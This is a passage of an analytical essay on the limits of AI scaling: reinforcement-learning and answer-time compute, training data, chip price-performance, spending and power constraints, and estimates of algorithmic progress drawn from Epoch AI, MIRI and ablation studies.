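Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, M is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using M achieves 50% of the possible gain, ten times M achieves 91%, and a hundred times M achieves 99%.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long reinforcement learning run closely predicted the next 50,000. Below its performance ceiling, reinforcement learning can therefore be about as predictable as ordinary training, although this test covered only a doubling of compute.

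The ceiling is a bigger problem for Harris than the Chinchilla curve, because even exponential growth in compute cannot get past it, so developers have to change something else. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model. A larger model also raised it and, according to an updated edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The ceiling therefore applies to one combination of model, method and problems, and is little evidence about the limits of AI as a whole.

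Recent growth in reinforcement learning also started from a small base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of it, 3.75% of the compute for the model's original training. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much as its predecessor, o1. Starting from DeepSeek's share, two tenfold increases would make reinforcement learning use more compute than the original training. After that, it can grow only as fast as total compute budgets do.

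Success in one field may not carry over to others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields, one improved and the other got worse. Scaling curves also predicted later training better for some fields and mixes of problems than for others. Since superhuman general capability covers nearly all tasks, developers may have to pay for such training in each field separately.

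### Computing at answer time

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. OpenAI's chart for o1, which Ord discusses in his essay for Forethought, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising by roughly the same amount each time answer-time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Chess programs showed the same pattern when they used more computing power to choose each move.

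Longer reasoning can still change what a model can do. On Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn without reasoning first, whereas the reasoning model R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Repeated attempts bring slower gains. On a planning test called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that a model solved 3.8% of the problems at its first attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts, a gain of about three percentage points for each doubling of compute. If each attempt had a 3.8% chance of success on every problem, the model would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts, so most of the problems must have been far harder for it than the average suggests. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model solved 9.9% at the first attempt and 51% within 1,024.

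But more often, especially in mathematics, training raised the success rate on the first attempt and lowered it over 1,024 attempts. Part of what training added on the first attempt could already be gained by making many attempts, so the gains from training and answer-time compute do not simply add up. Many attempts are also useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. Developers also have to pay for answer-time compute with every question, while they pay for training once.

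### Data as a second input

More compute cannot fully make up for a lack of data. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have about half of Chinchilla's reducible error, because the amount of text is limited.

Training data therefore has to grow exponentially too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. LeCun's estimate of the internet's public text, 10¹⁴ bytes, is about 25 trillion tokens at four bytes per token. That is enough for the first model but only about a ninth of the amount estimated for the second, and the amount of text people write does not increase in step with model size.

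Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it repeatedly or paraphrasing it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) studies models that read their data up to 64 times. Models with the same loss on new text performed about equally well on other tasks, whether they had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. Repetition therefore improves performance on those tasks as long as it lowers the loss on new text. However, the largest of these models had only 600 million parameters, and there is a limit to what a model can learn from the same text.

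Developers also generate new data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can write many mathematics problems and solutions, and developers keep those that a program can verify. Models can also practise in simulated environments, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Wherever a computer can check the results, developers can use compute to generate data, so the supply of data can grow as fast as compute does.

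Elsewhere, AI companies depend on experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for them, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire, and that working too quickly would "just produce slop". Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that some of the necessary data does not exist yet because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects more efficient learning methods to solve the problem. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed. The teenager has already spent years learning how the physical world works, but the comparison still shows that learning does not have to take as much data as AI now needs. Until someone finds a more efficient method, a shortage of data will probably hold AI back most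 at tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly.

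## The record of chips, spending and power

Better chips account for a small part of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2020. Most of the growth came from developers spending more. This supports Harris's claim that AI can progress without Moore's law, but spending also grew exponentially, and spending cannot outgrow the world economy for long.

### Whether Moore's law still holds

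Nvidia's P100, an AI chip from 2016, has 15.3 billion transistors, and its Blackwell chip, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, according to the company's published specifications. That is 13.6 times as many, or a doubling roughly every 2.1 years, which is very close to the pace of Moore's law.

However, Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, each about as large as chipmaking machines can print. Each piece has 104 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the single piece of the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip from 2022. Transistor density has grown more slowly than transistor count, from about 25 million per square millimetre in the P100 to about 98 million in the H100, which implies a doubling about every three years. The transistor counts of Nvidia's AI chips still roughly follow Moore's law, but this is partly because each chip now contains more silicon.

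It is unclear how much further transistor density can rise. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a forum post, cites a warning from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems that logic chips are nearing fundamental limits. The warning is about the smallest useful transistor size, so better manufacturing tools would not solve the problem. The post also alludes to how often people predict the end of Moore's law.

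Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, also costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, adjusted for inflation, according to Epoch AI. It therefore offers only about 2.5 times as many transistors per dollar as the P100, which came out nine years earlier. Part of the price is Nvidia's profit margin, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen faster than the price buyers pay for it.

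The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the P100's performance with 13.6 times the transistors. Performance per transistor therefore rose about fifteen-fold, and much of that gain came from better design, such as circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications that neural networks use. As a result, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold even though transistors per dollar rose little.

### The researchers behind each doubling

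The finding by Bloom and colleagues that chipmakers needed ever more researchers comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020. They divide the growth of chip density into two parts:

growth rate of density = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of semiconductor researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, to an eighteenth of its starting level.

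Their figures also allow a guess at what would have happened without growth in research. Suppose that progress becomes harder as density rises, by the amount these figures imply, and that the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level. Density after t years would then have been about

(1 + 0.067t)^5.2

times its starting level. By 2014 it would have risen about 1,100-fold, compared with about three million-fold at a doubling every two years. Chips would still have improved without limit, as Harris's argument requires, but each doubling would have taken nearly eight years by the end.

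### What fivefold growth consists of

The compute used in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. These factors multiply to about 3.6, below the measured growth in compute of 4.17 a year, because data on some of the factors are missing for many models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter.

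Another way to divide the growth is by money. A run's compute equals the dollars spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so

growth due to spending = growth of compute ÷ growth of price-performance.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general (a factor of 1.33 a year) and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning (1.40 a year). If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and price-performance by 1.35, growth in spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.7 (5 ÷ 1.35).

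The current estimate of price-performance growth is higher, at a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which lowers the factor for spending to about 3.4. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is 4 to 6, and the interval for price-performance growth is 1.36 to 1.66. Combining the extremes gives a spending factor between 2.4 and 4.4. Epoch AI also estimates directly that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

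Spending in this sense includes longer runs, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Run length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which leaves about 2.4 for spending on more chips at once. The full division is then

5 ≈ 1.49 (price-performance) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 2.4 (spending on more chips).

Lower numerical precision complicates this division. A chip can typically do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's price-performance estimate corrects for this, but a count of training operations does not. If the largest runs had all moved from 16 bits to 8 over six years, this would have added about 12% a year to the growth in compute and lowered the factor for chip spending from 2.4 to about 2.1. Developers can halve precision only a few more times, and very low precision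 can make training less accurate.

Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If price-performance had improved by 49% a year throughout, cheaper computing would account for about a tenfold increase, and Moore's law for less than that. More spending, longer runs and lower precision would account for the remaining thousandfold increase.

### If spending stops growing

The table shows how fast training compute would grow if different sources of its growth weakened. The third row assumes that spending on each of the largest training runs grows by 68% a year, about as fast as spending on AI chips is growing now.

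| Assumption | Yearly growth factor | Years until compute is 100 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| All trends since 2020 continue | 5 | 2.9 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Spending per run grows by 68% a year | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Spending per run grows by 3% a year, about as fast as the economy | 1.53 | 10.7 |
| Spending per run stays flat | 1.49 | 11.5 |
| Spending stays flat and price-performance doubles every 2.46 years | 1.33 | 16 |

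Growth in the bottom row is still exponential, but a hundredfold increase takes 16 years instead of three. Better chips have accounted for the smaller part of the growth so far, but they would account for nearly all of it if spending levelled off.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer first. Epoch AI estimates that it makes little economic sense to train for more than about nine months, because a developer that starts later can use newer chips and better methods and may finish first. It expects the largest runs to reach this length around 2027. Developers could then make up for the lost growth in compute by using more chips, but that takes more money and electricity at any one time.

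### How long spending can keep growing

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by the growth in price-performance implies that chip spending grows by about 68% a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows twice as fast as the computing power of the chips sold. Longer runs explain some of the difference, and the rest suggests that the largest runs use a growing share of the world's AI chips, which can't continue indefinitely.

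Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. World economic output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If spending grew by 68% a year and output stayed the same, spending would exceed output in a little over nine years. If spending grew 3.4-fold a year, as it has for the largest training runs, it would exceed output in less than four. Spending growth will have to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

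Capital spending is still rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still be unable to meet demand. Some of that money pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and maintenance rather than new computing power.

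AI companies' own compute spending has grown faster. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies like these can outpace the industry for a while because they still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Once they use most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

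Investors might also stop paying before the economy sets a limit. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and quotes an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and need to finance data centres before customers pay for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the largest AI developers. Both may be right, because a leading developer can probably raise money on better terms than a smaller chip-rental company.

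### Why bigger projects take longer

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that growth would slow before the money ran out. They expected investors to expand in stages and check the returns before paying for the next one. Larger stages take longer to build, so investors also wait longer for results. Edelman and Ho estimated the wait, or lead time, at different levels of investment:

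| What a developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

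These figures imply that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho thought longer lead times would delay the cluster to around 2035, because the delays accumulate from stage to stage.

The delay may be shorter than that. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and investors might not wait for full returns if earlier signs were good enough. Edelman and Ho also thought it plausible that lead times would grow only about half as much as they expected.

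Spending has not slowed since Edelman and Ho wrote. OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate they assumed, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI's stock of compute grew threefold a year, a simple extrapolation would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to 2029. Edelman and Ho's argument could still hold, because they expected the longest delays at investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, when developers need new chip factories. They also expected training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

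### Power, memory and chipmaking machines

In 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

- Electricity supply would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- Chip production would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
- Training data would allow about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
- Delays in passing data through very large models would allow about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

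Electricity was the tightest limit in these central estimates, though their ranges are wide. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach the electricity limit in early 2029. But Epoch AI still says in its November 2026 summary that current trends appear set to continue through 2030.

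Power needs grow because computing performance grows faster than energy efficiency. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has risen about 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites the same study's figure of about 34% a year for improvement in energy efficiency. Dividing 2.5 by 1.34 gives power growth of about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading supercomputer needs one gigawatt today, its successor four years later would need about 12. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that a single site could get 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a network of sites 2 to 45. Developers would probably have to spread a 12-gigawatt training run over several sites.

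Plans for the largest data centres are roughly in line with this. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, an increase of slightly less than 2.5-fold a year. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

Some analysts now think chips are a tighter limit than electricity. Dylan Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that power will not be a problem in the United States. He expects the main constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. He also expects a severe shortage of memory, which AI chips need in large amounts to hold a model and supply it with data.

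An H100 is worth more today than three years ago, according to Patel. This is one sign of scarcity, because older chips normally lose value when better ones appear. *The Epoch Brief* describes an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Scarce memory and chips could raise prices and slow the growth of price-performance. The 49% figure would not yet show this because its data end in 2025.

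### Physical limits on efficiency

Landauer's limit is the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. This ratio overstates how much chips could improve, because a 16-bit operation involves many bits and chips also lose energy in their wires.

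*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a 2023 study by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, makes a more practical estimate. It adds up the energy that standard silicon chips lose when transistors switch, signals travel along wires and current leaks. Its central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. If efficiency grew by 34% a year, chips would reach that limit around 2041.

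Such a limit would end growth in computing per unit of energy for this kind of chip. Developers could still build more chips and supply more electricity, or switch to another technology, though nobody knows whether one would be ready in time.

### Dettmers and Fu on the hardware wall

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks the end of useful hardware progress is much closer. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who discuss superintelligence treat computing as an abstract idea, which he calls a fundamental misunderstanding because "computation is physical" (also quoted in Appel, 2025, *Quoting Tim Dettmers*). Chips need time and energy to move data between memory and the circuits that process it. Making those circuits faster helps little if they spend most of their time waiting for data.

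Dettmers also argues that graphics processors will no longer improve meaningfully. In his view, their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Since he thinks linear progress in AI takes exponentially growing resources, he expects AI progress to nearly stop when these gains end.

Dan Fu, who works on chip software at the computing company Together AI, replied a week later. According to the company's summary, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he accepts that hardware has constraints but argues that developers waste much of their chips' capacity. Large training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' peak performance, and models answering users often achieve less than 10%. He sees further gains in 4-bit training.

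Raising training runs from 20% of peak performance to 100%, which is impossible in practice, would give a fivefold gain. Moving from 8 bits to 4 could double that. The tenfold total would equal less than a year and a half of growth at the current rate of fivefold a year. In 22 models with data, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by only about 10% a year. At that pace, going from 20% to 60% would take more than eleven years. Developers can also make Fu's gains only once, and Dettmers sees the same weakness in recent chips.

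Fu also argues that today's models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and the effects of the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 chips, have yet to appear. If so, AI could keep improving for a while after chips stop improving. This would delay the effects of Dettmers's wall but not remove it.

The price record counts against the strong form of Dettmers's claim. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 has about 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, after correcting for the number of bits. But these figures use peak performance, which leaves out the problem of moving data that Dettmers emphasises. By another Epoch AI measure, which includes memory and communication between chips, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that engineers are still finding ways around the bottleneck,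 though one year of growth cannot rule out that progress will stall a few years from now.

Fu and Dettmers agree more about what AI can already do. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommend AI agents for practical work, and Fu says agents can already help write the specialised software that makes chips run efficiently. Their dispute is partly about what counts as AGI, since Fu puts more weight on usefulness.

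Dettmers's conclusion about AGI requires both that hardware will stop improving and that the remaining gains are too small to reach AGI. Suppose that silicon can still become 80 times as efficient, that software can use five times as much of each chip's peak performance, and that the largest training runs get ten times the electricity. Together these would give those runs 4,000 times as much computing power. Growing fivefold a year, they would reach that limit in a little over five years, but nobody knows whether superhuman general capability needs more.

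In an older forum comment, Dettmers wrote that the human brain runs on about 20 watts and computes far more densely than any classical computer people will ever be able to design. Silicon packed that tightly would overheat, and he doubted that anyone could manufacture it. He also considered stacked memory barely economical because so many units were faulty, but it is now standard in AI chips. His comparison with the brain is a reason to doubt that silicon can match its efficiency, but it also suggests that general intelligence does not require gigawatts of power.

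## Measurements of progress from better algorithms

If chips, budgets and power supplies all stopped growing, developers could still improve AI by using the same computers better. Further progress would then depend on algorithmic efficiency, which researchers measure in two ways. One is to fit a formula to data on past models, separating the effect of compute from the effect of newer methods. These data cover the largest models, but many things changed at once from one model to the next. The other is to run old and new methods side by side, which lets researchers change one thing at a time but is usually too expensive at the scale of the largest models.

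### New chess programs on old computers

Chess is well suited to measuring progress from better algorithms because a new program can run on a slow computer, and Elo ratings measure how well it plays. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested how much computing power a modern program would have needed to play as well as Kasparov. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has good enough algorithms.

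Hippke had the program Stockfish 8 play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. To imitate a slower computer, Hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine in a game, then used old speed tests to match each limit to processors from a particular year. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating, 2850, at 68 million instructions per second. A 1994 personal computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor ran about 70 million. With a modern program, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him, and a slightly faster one would have been superhuman. The dates could be off by up to two years.

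Hippke found that better algorithms were equivalent to at most a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on the even slower computers of the 1980s, because a program that can examine very few positions plays badly however well it chooses them. Hippke suspected that further work on programs for such machines would have diminishing returns. This matters for Harris's argument because it suggests that algorithms for a fixed computer can keep improving for a long time and still approach a limit.

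Chess may be a poor guide to AI in general. Its rules never change and every game has a clear result, so programmers can easily tell whether a revision helps. Hippke also gave Stockfish more memory than old computers had. Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor, and some networks would not fit on such a machine. Today's language models are far larger neural networks.

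The experiment also doesn't measure the computing power needed to find the better algorithms. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computing had never become cheaper, most of the clever ideas "would not have happened", because researchers find them through trial and error on fast machines. If so, Hippke's result shows what a 1994 computer could have done with the right program, but not whether anyone with only 1994 computers would have written it.

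### Estimates from the history of language models

The usual starting point for language models is a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted the Chinchilla scaling law to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, with one change. They replaced each model's size N and training data D with effective values that grow with the year Y:

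N_eff = N × e^(u(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(v(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a base year, and u and v are fitted constants. If u and v are positive, a newer model performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more data. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

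This approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false" in his review for Epoch AI. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the formula understates how much the methods contributed. If developers with poor methods compensate with more compute, the formula overstates it. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

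The measured gain from better methods also depends on the performance target. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easier target would have made better methods look less important, because early models could have reached it with a moderate increase in compute. With a harder target, early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so nearly all of the progress would have seemed to come from better methods.

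Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided relying on a single target. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, the same approach that Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

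These numbers give a direct estimate of how much progress would remain without growth in training compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units, more than half as much. Ho, Denain and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon. By that formula, the time horizon would double about every seven and a half months with fixed training compute, compared with about every four months at the actual pace.

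However, the fixed-compute gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or between a fifth and nine-tenths of the actual pace. Most of this range comes from uncertainty in k. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly efficiency gain, while the Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A lower k means that compute appears to help less, which leaves more of the progress to be explained by better methods.

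### Why catching up is faster

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest of the 2025 estimates. Unlike the others, it measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after some model has already reached it. For each level, it fits a line through the models that set new records for low training compute. The median line implies a 16-fold reduction each year, and a weighted average implies nearly 60-fold.

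Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible and may know how others reached it. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied and used about 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't by itself produce a higher one, so a high rate of catch-up is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

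MIRI's results also vary between levels of capability, from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high average, because later developers could easily improve on them. Without those models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the method was unreliable, partly because developers may train newer models to do well on the benchmarks.

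Comparing GPT-5 with xAI's Grok 4 shows how such estimates can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a month of algorithmic progress, a year at the same rate would bring a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. The difference in compute probably reflects mainly a difference between the two companies' methods.

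| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly initial training | About 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models' benchmark scores | About 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times, around a best guess of 20 |
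| Ho's own guess for Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

The estimates also cover different stages of training. After the initial training, developers use reinforcement learning and other methods known as post-training. The 2024 study left post-training out, and the others capture it only in part, because developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on it. Individual post-training improvements can be large. Ho's review lists an estimate that, on some tests, early reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute.

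Other evidence also supports a several-fold gain each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does much better on a broad set of exam questions. Ho calculates that this corresponds to a twofold to fivefold gain each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models. The three figures are similar, but they measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they measured the same quantity.

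### Removing improvements one at a time

A yearly rate does not show which improvements produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them with ablation experiments, which remove one component and measure how much worse the system gets. They started with a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters), the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. They replaced its parts with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

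| Newer component | What it does | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Shapes the signals that pass through the network | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser, compared with plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 times |
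| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change the size of those adjustments over time | Under 1.05 times |

The gains did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that lacked four of the newer components. The separate ablations implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They think this happened because parts of a system suit one another, so an old part hurts performance more among new parts than among other old ones. If they are right, multiplying published gains will overestimate their combined effect.

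They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. An LSTM reads text in order, updating a summary of what it has read after each word. All the improvements together, including the change of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time raised the total to about 76-fold. The gain in the historical data was 22,000-fold, nearly 300 times as large.

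### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of network at many sizes and found a possible explanation. An improvement is scale-dependent if the proportion of compute it saves changes with the size of the training run, and scale-independent if that proportion stays the same. The change from LSTMs to Transformers had a large effect on how performance improved with scale, while the newer Transformer components had almost no effect on it.

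Their fitted curves allow a worked example. With C for compute and a floor of 1.9, the loss above the floor is

- 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for an LSTM, and
- 74.9 × C^(−0.089) for the Retro Transformer.

With 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Retro Transformer has a loss of about 1.87 above the floor. An LSTM needs about 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to get there, or about 62 times as much. The same calculation at other scales gives the following gains:

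| Compute for the Transformer (FLOP) | How many times as much an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 280 |
| 10²² | 1,300 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 4.5 times as large, although nobody has invented anything new in the meantime.

Another scale-dependent improvement was the change from OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla balance between model size and data. At 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to replacing LSTMs with Transformers that followed the 2020 advice, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla balance, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, which leaves only a factor of 6.5 between their estimate and the historical one. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

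That total depends on extending the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude in compute, as Ho notes. Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still matched the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better settings for the LSTM might also have reduced the difference. The two changes remained the main source of progress in all of these variations, so that finding is more certain than the size of the gain.

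### What would remain if compute stood still

If a developer that can never use more than 10¹⁸ FLOP in a training run replaces its LSTM with a Transformer, its training becomes about 62 times as efficient, and this gain happens only once. For a rival whose compute grows to 10²² FLOP, the advantage of the same change rises to about 1,300-fold. Someone who fitted a curve to the rival's models would record a further twentyfold gain from "better algorithms", but the developer with fixed compute would never get that gain.

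The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which method the new one is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with one scale-independent improvement that doubles their efficiency. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at exactly twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which draws on an earlier version of these results, projects that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of that slower progress would have come from one change, the switch to Transformers.

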